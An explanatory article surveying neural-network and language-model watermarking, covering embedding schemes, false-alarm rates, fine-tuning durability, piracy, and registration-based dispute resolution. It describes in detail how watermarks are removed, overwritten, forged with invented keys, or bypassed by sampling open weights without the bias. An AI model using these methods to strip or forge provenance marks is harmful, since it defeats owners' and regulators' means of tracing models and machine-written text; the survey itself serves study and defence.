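# Neural-Network Watermarks and Fine-Tuning: Trainability against Tamper Resistance

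## Model watermarks and fine-tuning

A model watermark is a mark deliberately embedded in a neural network so that its owner can later recognise the network or its outputs. It differs from a fingerprint, which is an identifying trace that nobody embedded. Watermarks have two main uses. A company that has paid for a long training run may want to prove that a copy on somebody else's server came from its network. A developer may also want to tell its model's text from human writing, now partly for legal reasons in Europe. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's briefing, free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) should carry a watermark under the EU's final code of practice. The marking duty behind the code has applied since 2 December 2026 to systems already on the market before August.

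Both uses become less reliable once the owner shares the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Anyone may download, run and retrain the weights of an open-weight model, and retraining can erase a watermark or add a rival one.

### Training and retraining

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its weights are the numbers those operations use. Large language models have billions of weights. Training means finding weights that give a low loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. When the network gives a probability to each possible answer, the usual loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01.

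Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Write θ for the list of all the weights and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of the same length, which gives for each weight how fast the loss rises as that weight grows. One step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The small number η is the learning rate. If a weight is 0.50, its gradient entry is 2, and η is 0.01, the step moves the weight to 0.48. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times, usually on a fresh batch of examples each time.

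The formula applies whether the starting weights are random or come from somebody else's training run. In the latter case, the process is called incremental training. Its common form is fine-tuning, which trains a network further on a smaller dataset to adapt it to a task or style. Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one task as the starting point for another, as when a hospital takes a network that sorts everyday photographs and trains it to sort X-rays.

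Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and each adapted copy is as big as the original. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs less memory and storage and has become very popular. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only an addition to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA. B is a tall, thin matrix and A a short, wide one, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, is small. A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, as in GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 98,000 when r = 4. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. Afterwards the user can keep BA as a small separate file or add it into W₀ and run the result like any other network. Hu and colleagues estimate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take about 354 gigabytes with LoRA, compared with 35 terabytes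 for a hundred full copies.

This trainability, meaning how cheaply someone can teach a network new behaviour without losing what it already does, is a large part of why people want the weights. A user with modest resources can build on a training run they could never have paid for, and can keep improving the model as more data comes in. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, pointed to almost 200,000 edited models on the sharing site Hugging Face, with over 200 million downloads. A watermark that survived only because nobody could retrain the network would defeat much of the purpose of releasing the weights.

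### What a watermarking scheme consists of

A watermarking scheme has an embedding procedure, a secret key and a test. *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for image classifiers by Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), defines embedding as a procedure that takes a key, a message and a network and returns a marked network. Extraction takes the key and a suspect network and returns a message. The test then compares the two messages bit by bit, and the watermark counts as present if the share of matching bits reaches a preset threshold.

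Multi-bit schemes carry a message the owner chooses, such as a name or a customer number, while zero-bit schemes record only that the mark is there. With a multi-bit scheme, an owner can mark each customer's copy differently and work out whose copy leaked.

The mark can sit in the weights themselves. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, the first attempt of this kind by their own account, took one layer of an image network, averaged its filters into a single list of weights w, and used a matrix X of random numbers as the secret key. Each row of X yields one bit. Multiply the entries of the row by the corresponding weights and add up the products; the bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Suppose w is (0.2, −0.5, 0.1). A row (1, −1, 2) gives 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9, so the bit is 1, while a row (−2, 1, 1) gives −0.4 − 0.5 +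 0.1 = −0.8, so the bit is 0. To write a chosen message, the owner adds a second term to the loss during training:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, E_R is large when the extracted bits disagree with the message, and λ sets the balance between them. Uchida and colleagues argue that adding E_R need not hurt the network's performance, because a large network has many settings of the weights that do the task about equally well, and E_R only steers training towards one that also encodes the message. An unmarked network would match about 128 bits of a 256-bit message by chance, with a standard deviation of 8, so a match on 192 bits would be overwhelming evidence of the watermark.

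Reading those bits requires the weights. An owner who can only query a suspect network needs a watermark in its behaviour. A trigger set provides one, using secret inputs that the owner has trained the network to answer in chosen, unusual ways. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used 100 abstract images and gave each a random label, such as "automobile". They mixed two of these images into every training batch. To test a suspect network, the owner shows it all 100 images and counts how many of its answers match the assigned labels. With ten possible labels, a network that wasn't trained on these images should match about ten.

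Any network makes mistakes, and a fraudster could collect some of them and present them as a trigger set. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues have the owner publish a cryptographic commitment to the images and labels in advance, which fixes them at that date without revealing them. Revealing the images in public proves the mark only once, because anyone who sees them can then train the network to answer differently on them. Adi and colleagues also sketch a protocol that proves the mark without revealing the images.

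For language models, the watermark usually goes into the generated text. To write each token, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, and samples the next token. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that changes the scores before sampling. The previous token and a secret key seed a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a green list of favoured tokens and a red list of the rest. The scheme then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token.

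Setting δ = 2 multiplies the odds of a green token relative to a red one by about 7.4. If a green word and a red word would otherwise be equally likely, the green one is chosen 88% of the time. The bias has little effect where only one word makes sense. If "Obama" follows "Barack" with probability 99% and is red, it still appears at least 93% of the time. This protects the quality of the text, but it leaves only a weak watermark in predictable text, such as most lines of computer code.

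To test a text, the owner regenerates the lists with the key and counts the green tokens. A writer who knows nothing of the lists should hit green at the rate γ, the green list's share of the vocabulary. For G green tokens out of T, the test computes how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a 36-token text contains 28 green tokens. Since γ is one quarter, we would expect 9 by chance. The probability of getting 28 by luck is about 6 in 100 trillion.

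### Detection rates and false alarms

Every such test needs a cut-off. A lower cut-off catches more marked texts but also wrongly flags more unmarked ones, so a claim that a test catches 95% of marked texts means little without its false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of marked items that the test catches at a stated false-alarm rate (the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate). Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a cut-off of z = 4, which gives a false alarm on about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. *OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) reports detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a common choice in research. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 honest essays would flag about 100 of them.

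### Text watermarks once the weights are public

The sampling program, which is separate from the network, applies the green-list bias described above. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls that program, but someone who has downloaded the weights can write another one or use standard software to sample from the model's unbiased probabilities, without any retraining. The user may not even intend to evade the watermark, as Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) remark in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, since ordinary sampling produces unmarked text by default.

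For an open-weight model, the bias has to be in the weights so that ordinary sampling reproduces it. Gu and colleagues use a form of distillation, in which one model is trained to imitate another. The teacher is a language model with its green-list sampling program, and the student is a copy of that model, trained by gradient descent until its own probabilities match the biased ones. Bakshi and colleagues instead add a calculated offset to the model's last layer, which produces the token scores. The model's owner has to keep the original last layer secret, because anyone with both versions could subtract one from the other to recover the offset. The method therefore cannot help a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

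Moving the mark into the weights closes the easy escape. It also exposes the mark to everything that users do to weights.

### What owners ask of a watermark

The least controversial requirement is that a watermark should not reduce the model's quality. Individual weights don't matter in themselves, so quality is measured by performance. A marked classifier should be as accurate as an unmarked one, and a marked language model should write as well as an unmarked one.

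Durability is how well a watermark survives ordinary changes made by users who are not trying to remove it and may not know it exists. Gloaguen and colleagues sort these changes into four groups: fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision), pruning (setting some weights to zero) and merging (combining the weights of several models). Durability in this sense concerns edits to the weights. Whether a text watermark survives paraphrasing is a separate problem that also arises for closed models.

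Resistance to removal is how well a watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. An attacker tries to change the network so that the owner's test no longer detects the watermark but the network stays useful. The attacker can choose the training data and learning rate for this purpose, and can combine methods. One attack in the survey by Lukas and colleagues first moves the weights far from their original values, which lowers accuracy somewhat, and then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy. Another trains a new network on the marked network's outputs.

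A watermark that ordinary fine-tuning erases cannot resist deliberate removal, because an attacker can do whatever an ordinary user does. But a watermark that survives extensive ordinary fine-tuning may still be quickly removed by someone trying to destroy it. Earlier papers tend to call both properties "robustness". Uchida and colleagues, for example, list fine-tuning as the most feasible attack, though most people who fine-tune a model are not attacking anything. When a paper reports that a watermark survived, the reader has to check whether it tested ordinary fine-tuning or deliberate removal.

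The remaining requirement is resistance to piracy, in which someone adds their own watermark to another person's network in order to claim it. The original mark may be intact, but if both marks pass their tests, a court has two apparent owners and the first mark no longer proves much. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) also describes a stronger version, takeover, in which the pirate's mark replaces the owner's. Resistance to removal does not solve this problem and can make it worse, because if nobody can remove a mark made by the procedure, nobody can remove the pirate's. Adi and colleagues acknowledged this conflict in their definitions.

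### The attacker

In most of this literature, the attacker has the weights, some data, and less computing power than the original training took. They know the embedding procedure, because the owner has published it or because it would eventually leak, but they do not know the key. They also want a working network, so they cannot remove the watermark by simply setting every weight to zero.

The attacker's data and computing power are assumed to be limited because an attacker with enough of both could train a new, unmarked network from scratch. Adi and colleagues note that such an attacker always succeeds, so the most a scheme can promise is that removing the mark will take about as much data and computation as starting over. Roughly, they define a mark as persistent if any method that removes it in a given time and leaves the network accurate could also have produced an accurate network in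 the same time from any starting point, even a useless one. Starting from the marked network then gives the attacker no advantage. Lukas and colleagues use a similar measure in practice. They call an attack fast if it takes less than a quarter of the original training time and slow if it takes more than three quarters. They also assume that at most a third of the attacker's data is correctly labelled. For a large language model, even one per cent of the original computation allows a great deal of fine-tuning, so an attack can involve extensive fine-tuning and still count as fast.

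Li and colleagues trace the difficulty to what they call incremental trainability. An owner can add a watermark to a finished network with gradient updates, but customers use the same kind of update to adapt the network, and attackers use it to remove the watermark or add their own. Can a network take little compute to retrain and still hold a watermark that retraining can neither remove nor supplement with a rival? If not, must a scheme give up the network's usefulness, open access to its weights, a freely chosen message, or protection against a determined attacker?

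## Adding a second watermark by further training

The argument by Li and colleagues that incremental training makes piracy possible has three premises:

1. The owner adds the watermark by further training, at a small fraction of what the network cost.
2. A trainable network can take on more such additions without losing accuracy at its ordinary task.
3. An attacker who holds the weights can train them too.

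It follows that the attacker can add a second watermark with the same standing as the first.

The argument depends on the watermark being independent of the network's ordinary task. Training a classifier to label an abstract picture "automobile" barely changes how it classifies photographs. Owners want this independence because nobody would buy a network damaged by its watermark. But it also lets a pirate add a second watermark without damaging the network.

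### Do the premises hold?

Further training can add a watermark to a finished network without lowering its accuracy. Adi and colleagues trained an 18-layer image network without a watermark on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it reached 93.42% accuracy. When they continued training a finished network with the trigger set mixed in, it ended at 93.65% and gave the assigned label to all 100 trigger images.

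Li and colleagues rebuilt Adi's scheme on four tasks and attacked it to test whether a second watermark could be added to a network, and whether an attacker would have the resources to do it. The attacker had the weights and 5,000 of the original training images, which is a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set and just over one per cent of the face data. The attacker trained the network on a new trigger set for ten epochs (passes through the training data), or one epoch for the face task.

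| Task | Ordinary accuracy, before and after | Owner's watermark, before and after | Pirate's watermark, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 98.5% → 97.4% | 100% → 48.8% | 93% |
| Faces (YouTube Faces) | 98.4% → 95.4% | 99.8% → 53.3% | 98% |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 96.0% → 95.7% | 100% → 98.0% | 98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 84.7% → 84.0% | 100% → 98.2% | 98% |

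The attack embedded the pirate's watermark every time. The two watermarks coexisted on signs and photographs, but on digits and faces the owner's fell to about half, so the pirate's had begun to replace it. Li and colleagues also attacked a scheme in which the trigger is a small pattern stamped on an ordinary image. In that attack, the pirate's watermark reached 100% on all four tasks, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points.

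In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) tested eleven trigger-set schemes on five image datasets and found all of them vulnerable to piracy.

The premises look sound for image classifiers of the size tested, which are tiny by current standards. The conclusion is less certain, because a second watermark can be present and pass its test without carrying the same weight as the first if a judge can tell which came first. Most people replying to the argument look for a way to establish that order.

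### Watermarks trained in from the start

Adi and colleagues compared adding a trigger set to a finished network with mixing it into the training data from the start. Both methods gave 100% accuracy on the trigger set and almost the same ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ordinary accuracy was 73.62% and 73.67%, compared with 74.01% without a watermark.

Watermarks trained in from the start withstood fine-tuning better than those added afterwards. Adi and colleagues assumed a strong attacker, who could fine-tune with as many examples and epochs as the original training, but only at the original training's last and lowest learning rate. They fine-tuned either the last layer or all layers, starting with the last layer's weights either intact or randomised. Watermarks trained in from the start kept roughly the same trigger accuracy under all four treatments. Watermarks added afterwards did no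 better under any of them, and on CIFAR-100 they lost a great deal of trigger accuracy when the attacker randomised the last layer and then retrained all layers.

Adi and colleagues then tested a piracy attack. They took a network trained from the start with a trigger set and added a second set of 100 images, training for as many epochs as the first set had received. The network then held both watermarks. Next they fine-tuned all its layers on ordinary data, with and without a randomised last layer. The network still recognised the original trigger images, with slightly higher accuracy than before, but its accuracy on the second set dropped sharply.

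This result suggests that a judge could test ownership by fine-tuning the disputed network and seeing whose watermark fades, but Li and colleagues found the opposite on all four of their tasks. They matched the number of embedding epochs and then fine-tuned for ten epochs. On digits, signs and photographs, the pirate's watermark kept an average of 82% after fine-tuning, while the original fell to 57%. Their networks were smaller than Adi's, which may explain the difference, but neither team tested this by varying network size.

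Even if Adi's result is right, it answers only part of the argument. The pirate can still embed a watermark that passes its test, and the result bears only on how much that watermark should count as evidence of ownership. It also requires the owner to have embedded the watermark from the first step of training, so it doesn't help an owner who wants to mark an existing network. Adi and colleagues gave the two trigger sets equal training to make the comparison fair, but a real pirate can train for longer, or rehearse the judge's fine-tuning in advance and strengthen whatever fades. I would not expect a court to rely much on a test whose outcome one party can tune, especially when two teams have reported opposite results.

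Watermarks trained in from the start showed some durability when Adi and colleagues reused the network for a new task. Because the new task had different labels, they set aside the original last layer and put it back to test the watermark. After 20 epochs on STL-10, another photograph collection, a network first trained on CIFAR-10 still gave the assigned label to 72 of the 100 trigger images, and one first trained on CIFAR-100 did so for 62. A network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes, still labeled all 100 as assigned after further training on ImageNet, but only 24 after training on CIFAR-10. With a thousand possible labels, 24 is far more than chance would produce, but it would still fail the paper's formal test, which allows a miss rate of about the network's ordinary error rate.

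### Null embedding

Li and colleagues propose a more drastic defence, null embedding, which is meant to make a model's ordinary accuracy depend on its watermark. They reason that piracy works because the two are independent.

The owner starts with a pattern of black and white pixels, typically a 6 by 6 block at some position in the image. To stamp an image, the owner changes its pixel values to 2,000 where the pattern is white and −2,000 where it is black, and leaves the rest unchanged. These values are far outside the ordinary range of 0 to 1. For example, suppose three neighbouring pixels have values of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5. If the first is under a white part of the pattern, the second is under a black part and the third is outside the pattern, they become 2,000, −2,000 and 0.5.

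The owner trains the network to ignore the stamp. A stop sign with the pattern on it must still come out as a stop sign, and the same goes for every other image. This is the null part. The owner also trains the network to respond to the same block with black and white swapped: whatever the image shows, the answer must be one fixed label. Li and colleagues added this second part because some regions of an image hardly affect the answer anyway, so a network that had never seen a pattern might ignore it by accident. Write x for an image, y for its correct label, p for the pattern, p′ for the pattern with its colours swapped, y_W for the fixed label and ℓ for the loss. Training then minimises

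ℓ(x, y) + α·ℓ(x stamped with p′, y_W) + β·ℓ(x stamped with p, y)

where α and β set the weight of the two watermark terms.

The owner uses a private cryptographic key to sign a string containing their name and the time. Hash functions turn any input into a fixed-length output that nobody can feasibly reverse. Here they convert the signature into the block's colours, its position and the label y_W, so the owner cannot freely choose the pattern. In a dispute, an authority checks the signature, regenerates the pattern, and requires the network to pass both the ignoring and the responding test on more than 80% of images.

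All this has to happen during the first training, because the aim is to shape the rules for ordinary classification while they form. Li and colleagues hypothesize that different patterns confine training to different regions of the possible solutions. A pirate who adds a new pattern later would have to move the network out of the first region, destroying what it had learned, and then retrain it on the task in the second.

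The experiments are consistent with this explanation. For each of six tasks (the four above, plus recognising spoken digits and recognising human activity from motion sensors), Li and colleagues trained ten watermarked networks and tried 50 pirate patterns on each. Training in a pirate watermark for ten epochs, or one for faces, cut ordinary accuracy from 87–99% to 11–36%. Accuracy on the pirate's watermark reached only 5–28%, far below the threshold. Training for a hundred epochs helped the pirate little. On the digits task, a pirate with all the training data needed about ten times as many training steps as someone starting from random weights. With one per cent of the data, a million steps recovered only half the accuracy.

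The owner's watermark lowered ordinary accuracy modestly, by an average of 0.6 points across the six tasks, with the largest loss, two points, on CIFAR-10. Marked networks took at most 115% of the training time to come within 5% of the unmarked networks' accuracy.

Ordinary retraining still works. Li and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers for 50 epochs at the original learning rate, and neither the ordinary accuracy nor the watermark declined. To test transfer learning, they retrained a German traffic-sign network on American signs for 200 epochs. When they updated every layer, the marked network reached 93.4% on the new task, against 92.2% for an unmarked one. The marked network did slightly worse than the unmarked one when they updated only the newly added layers, at 75.7% against 79.1%.

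The American network no longer has the German label that the watermark requires, so before testing for the watermark, the authority puts back a last layer of the original size with random weights and trains the network for three epochs on clean German data. The watermark passed at 93% to 96%, depending on how many layers the transfer had changed. This test requires both the suspect's weights and the owner's data.

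So null embedding appears to affect training that teaches a new task differently from training that adds a rival null embedding. I am less sure why. Li and colleagues also report that an owner can embed several independent patterns at once during the first training without losing accuracy. Since one network can hold two patterns, the difficulty must lie in adding the second after the first. Part of the difficulty may be the size of the pixel values. A pixel of 2,000 overwhelms the other inputs in a network that has not learned to ignore it, and the resulting gradients could ruin the weights within a few steps. Li and colleagues did try much smaller learning rates on the digits task. Ordinary accuracy was then 91% to 95%, but accuracy on the pirate's watermark stayed between 13% and 19%. An attacker might do better by starting with a stamp of ordinary brightness and raising it gradually, or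 by capping the size of each step. The published tests vary the learning rate and the length of training but do not cover these options.

There are other weak points, some of which Li and colleagues raise themselves:

- Anyone who learns the pattern can erase the watermark with a small amount of training. Their remedy is to embed several patterns and reveal one at a time. But if an informed attacker can erase the mark that cheaply, ordinary accuracy does not depend on it very tightly.
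- A pirate who offers the stolen network as an online service can clip every pixel to the range from 0 to 1, which destroys the stamp before the network sees it. The test is only dependable for someone with direct access to the network.
- The owner has to choose the watermark before training and can never change it or add it to an existing network. For a company that has already spent months on a training run, this rules the method out.
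- The largest tests used networks with a handful of layers. Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to try ImageNet, and left text and audio input for later work.

No published attack seems to target null embedding. This is weak evidence that the scheme is robust, since few people appear to have tried to attack it. Null embedding was not among the eleven schemes that Lee and colleagues attacked.

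### Keys invented to fit a finished network

An ambiguity attack involves no training. The attacker leaves the weights unchanged and looks for a key that happens to fit them. Surveys such as *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) therefore treat forging a watermark and overwriting one as separate attacks.

In the scheme by Uchida and colleagues, a forger can easily make a secret key that extracts any message from any network. Each bit comes from multiplying a row of the key by the weights and checking whether the sum is positive. With the earlier weights (0.2, −0.5, 0.1), a forger who wants a 1 can use the weights themselves as the row, which gives 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.30. For a 0, the forger can flip all the signs in the row, which gives −0.30.

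A key made of copied weights would look suspicious, so Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, froze the network and used gradient descent to adjust a key until it produced a false 256-bit message. This took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the original training time, and the forged key's entries were hardly distinguishable from those of a real one. Against Adi's scheme, they added faint noise to ordinary pictures and tuned it until the network gave each picture a randomly assigned label. This took 100 seconds, and all the forged trigger images passed. Neither attack needed training data.

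Fan and colleagues then fine-tuned the networks for new tasks. The forged message in the weights still matched perfectly. The forged trigger images survived slightly better than the real ones, at 27.8% against 25.0% after fine-tuning on CIFAR-100. A judge who fine-tuned the network and chose the watermark that lasted longer would therefore have ruled for the forger.

They also claim that whenever a network's usefulness does not depend on the key, a forger can find another key that fits. The proof is the recipe just described, but it assumes that the judge will accept a key the claimant could have made up after seeing the weights. Adi's scheme was designed to exclude such keys by having the owner publish a commitment beforehand, so the attack works only against the trigger set, not the full protocol.

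Fan and colleagues' own remedy is to make the network perform badly without the right key, one of several designs that tie a watermark to accuracy. Li and colleagues object that the experiments in Fan and colleagues' paper show that an attacker can reverse-engineer working keys. *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (2023) later presented an attack designed specifically against this remedy.

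The signature in null embedding makes forging harder, but perhaps not as hard as Li and colleagues suggest. They point out that nobody can forge the owner's signature, but a pirate could use their own and sign millions of strings with slightly different times until one of the resulting patterns passed. How long that takes depends on how often a random pattern passes by chance. Li and colleagues tried 1,000 random watermarks on unmarked networks and none passed, but that is too few trials to rule out a rate of one in 100,000.

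### Letting a hashed key choose the weights

*Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) presents NeuralMark, which builds on Uchida's scheme and tries to block both forging and overwriting. The owner draws a random matrix K as the secret key and hashes it to produce the 256-bit watermark, so the owner cannot choose the message freely. If a forger adjusts K to fit the weights, the hash changes completely, and the forger has to start again with a different message.

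The same bits also determine which weights carry the watermark. The owner writes out a layer's weights in a row, repeats the bits alongside them, and keeps the weights next to a 1. The owner then repeats the process on the weights kept. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with 16 weights and two four-bit watermarks, 1010 for the owner and 0110 for a pirate. After one round, each has eight weights, four of which they share. After two rounds, each has four and they share none. With the default of four rounds, each party ends up with about a sixteenth of the layer, and two random watermarks overlap very little. The owner then averages groups of the chosen weights, which makes the result less sensitive to small changes, and trains the network so that these averages, multiplied by K, give the 256 bits.

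It matters that one hash fixes both the message and the location. In the 2026 conference version, Yao and colleagues point out that if the owner could choose the location separately, a forger could hash a very simple K, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and then pick weights whose signs happen to match the result.

A claim succeeds only if at least 227 of the 256 bits match. If the hash behaves like a random function, a made-up key has less than a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of matching that many, so a search like the one described for null embedding would be hopeless. The forging experiment adds little to this calculation, since Yao and colleagues tried only ten random watermarks, which matched about half the bits, as expected by chance.

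The overwriting tests are more informative. Yao and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, then gave an attacker 100 epochs to adapt it to CIFAR-10 while embedding a new watermark in the same layer. When the attacker put 1,000 times the usual weight on the new watermark, all of the owner's NeuralMark bits survived, while only 54% of the bits matched under Uchida's scheme, about what chance would give. Raising the learning rate did more damage:

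| Attacker's learning rate | NeuralMark: accuracy | NeuralMark: owner's bits matched | Uchida's scheme: accuracy | Uchida's scheme: owner's bits matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 93.65% | 100% | 93.30% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 91.76% | 99.60% | 92.17% | 73.04% |
| 0.01 | 91.58% | 92.18% | 91.79% | 62.10% |
| 0.1 | 75.2% | 50.78% | 79.68% | 47.26% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot remove the watermark without ruining the network, but the table leaves room for doubt. At a learning rate of 0.01, the match is only four points above the threshold of about 88%, and the network has lost two points of accuracy. At 0.1, the attack removes the watermark but also ruins the network. Yao and colleagues did not test the rates in between, which a careful attacker would try.

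More important for Li's argument, the attacker's own watermark reached 100% in these tests. NeuralMark protects the first watermark but does not stop an attacker from adding a second, so settling who owns the network requires some further procedure.

### Registration and other ways to settle a dispute

The obvious procedure is to register keys with a date. Adi and colleagues suggest that owners publish their commitments on a public, time-stamped board, such as a blockchain, before any dispute. This defeats ambiguity attacks on a released network, because a key invented to fit the weights must have been created after them. The time inside a null-embedding signature does not achieve this by itself, because the signer can choose any time. *FedSOV* (2023) describes a scheme for networks that several parties train together, which derives the watermark by hashing the owner's public signature key.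 This links the watermark to a person but does not establish when it was created.

Registration is weaker against piracy by further training. One scheme awards the network to whoever registered first, but Li and colleagues reply that the attacker may register before the owner does. A pirate could also register many keys in advance, obtain a network later, and embed one of those keys in it, so that the key's registration predates the network. A registry can prevent this by recording a hash of the marked weights along with each key, because the pirate cannot hash weights they do not yet have.

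A judge can also ask both parties for a working copy of the network with no watermark, as Lee and colleagues propose. The owner has one from before the watermark was added. The pirate had only the marked version, and a pirate who could remove the owner's watermark would have used the unmarked network and avoided the dispute. Lee and colleagues consider this argument decisive enough that they see no point in testing piracy on its own.

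However, the proposal is hard to use with the schemes above, because an owner who trained the watermark in from the first step never had an unmarked version and would have to train a second network to get one. In a variant used by Yao and colleagues, the owner instead submits a copy that contains only the owner's watermark. Every copy the pirate can produce contains both watermarks, so the pirate's must have come later. For an open-weight model, the public download can serve as the owner's copy, since its release date is earlier than the pirate's changes.

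A pirate might subtract their own watermark from the network and present the result as the unwatermarked original. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the owner's watermark would still be detectable in this supposed original, which would expose the pirate's claim as false.

Comparing copies does not expose an invented key, because a key that fits the released weights also fits the owner's identical copy. An owner therefore needs a hash or a dated registration to guard against invented keys, and a dated copy to guard against added watermarks. With both protections, the pirate's watermark no longer has equal standing, even though the pirate trained it into the network without difficulty. Li's premises still hold, but the conclusion fails for any owner who kept good records. Proof of ownership then depends partly on those records and on an institution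 that keeps them, and less on the watermark.

Registering trigger sets does not protect innocent companies from false accusations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) consider a dishonest accuser in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. Independently trained networks tend to make some of the same mistakes, and an accuser can construct inputs that fool many of them in the same way (transferable adversarial examples). If the accuser presents these inputs as a trigger set, an innocent company's network may test positive for the watermark. Because the inputs work on networks the accuser has never seen, the accuser can register them well in advance. Adi's security proof excludes this attack by assuming that a network's answers to trigger images are random unless someone trained it to give them. Liu and colleagues argue that, for common schemes, preventing false claims is as hard as preventing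 transferable adversarial examples.

In a real theft, comparing copies works only while the pirate's copy still contains the owner's watermark. Lee and colleagues regard the serious attack as one in which the pirate removes the owner's watermark and then adds a new one. The pirate and the owner then each have a working network with a single watermark, and the owner can't use their key to detect a watermark in the pirate's copy.

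## Why fine-tuning erases a watermark

Ordinary fine-tuning is often enough for a pirate to remove the owner's watermark before adding a new one. Many weight settings let a network do its task about equally well, but only some of them carry the watermark. During embedding, trigger images or an extra loss term keep the weights among those settings, but a user who fine-tunes the network later has neither. The loss on the user's data is the same whether the network labels an abstract trigger image an automobile or a frog, so if a training step changes that label, no later step corrects it.

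In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of a watermark during fine-tuning as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on one task and then on another loses its ability to perform the first. The trigger set is the first task and the fine-tuning data is the second. How quickly the network forgets the trigger set depends on where in the weights the watermark is stored.

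### A one-direction example

The following example is only an illustration. Let x measure how far the weights have moved in one particular direction, and suppose the loss on the task is

L(x) = ½cx²

The constant c is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum at x = 0. The marked network is at x = 1 and an unmarked one is at x = 0. The gradient is cx, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each training step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1c.

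With c = 1, the mark adds 0.5 to the loss, roughly equivalent to cutting the probability the network gives to the correct answer by two fifths. Fine-tuning multiplies x by 0.9 at every step, so half the mark is gone after seven steps and 0.5% remains after 50.

With c = 0.001, the mark adds 0.0005 to the loss, too little to notice. Each step multiplies x by 0.9999, so 99.5% of the mark remains after 50 steps, and losing half of it would take about 6,900 steps. An attacker who knows the direction can still remove the mark in a single edit, without any data, by setting x to 0, which also lowers the loss slightly.

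The owner could respond by making the task depend on the mark, so that the minimum moves to x = 1 and the loss becomes ½c(x − 1)². Erasing the mark now raises the loss by c/2, which is 0.5 when c = 1, and further training on the same task pulls x back towards 1. But most people fine-tune a network to make it do something else. If the new task has the same curvature and its minimum at x = 0, fine-tuning again leaves 0.5% of the mark after 50 steps, and losing the mark does not make the network worse at the new task.

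### The dilemma and its assumptions

Erasing a mark that the task depends on raises the original task's loss by c/2, and training on a new task removes a fraction 0.1c of the remaining mark at each step. Both increase with c, so the owner cannot make erasure more damaging without also making the mark easier to retrain away. For erasure to raise the loss by at least 0.05, c must be at least 0.1, and training on a new task then leaves at most 61% of the mark after 50 steps and less than 1% after 500. A mark in a flat direction survives ordinary fine-tuning, but an informed attacker can erase it with almost no increase in loss. Placing the mark in a steeper direction can deter erasure only by someone who still wants the model to do the original task.

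Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning*, write the watermark into differences between a filter's weights that have very little effect on the loss. In an image network, a 3 by 3 filter multiplies each small patch of its input by nine weights and adds up the products. If the input is completely uniform, only the sum of the weights affects the output, so a gradient step changes all nine by the same amount and leaves their differences unchanged. Tang and colleagues prove this for uniform inputs and show that it holds approximately for smoothly varying ones.

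By the same reasoning, an attacker can change the differences with little effect on the output. Tang and colleagues therefore add a loss term during training so that overwriting the mark lowers accuracy. But if accuracy depends on the mark, the example suggests that fine-tuning on a new task could move the mark again.

The dilemma assumes that the old and new tasks have similar curvature in the mark's direction. An owner could avoid it by placing the mark in a direction that is sharply curved for the original task and flat for all later ones, but to find one, the owner would have to predict which tasks users will train the model on.

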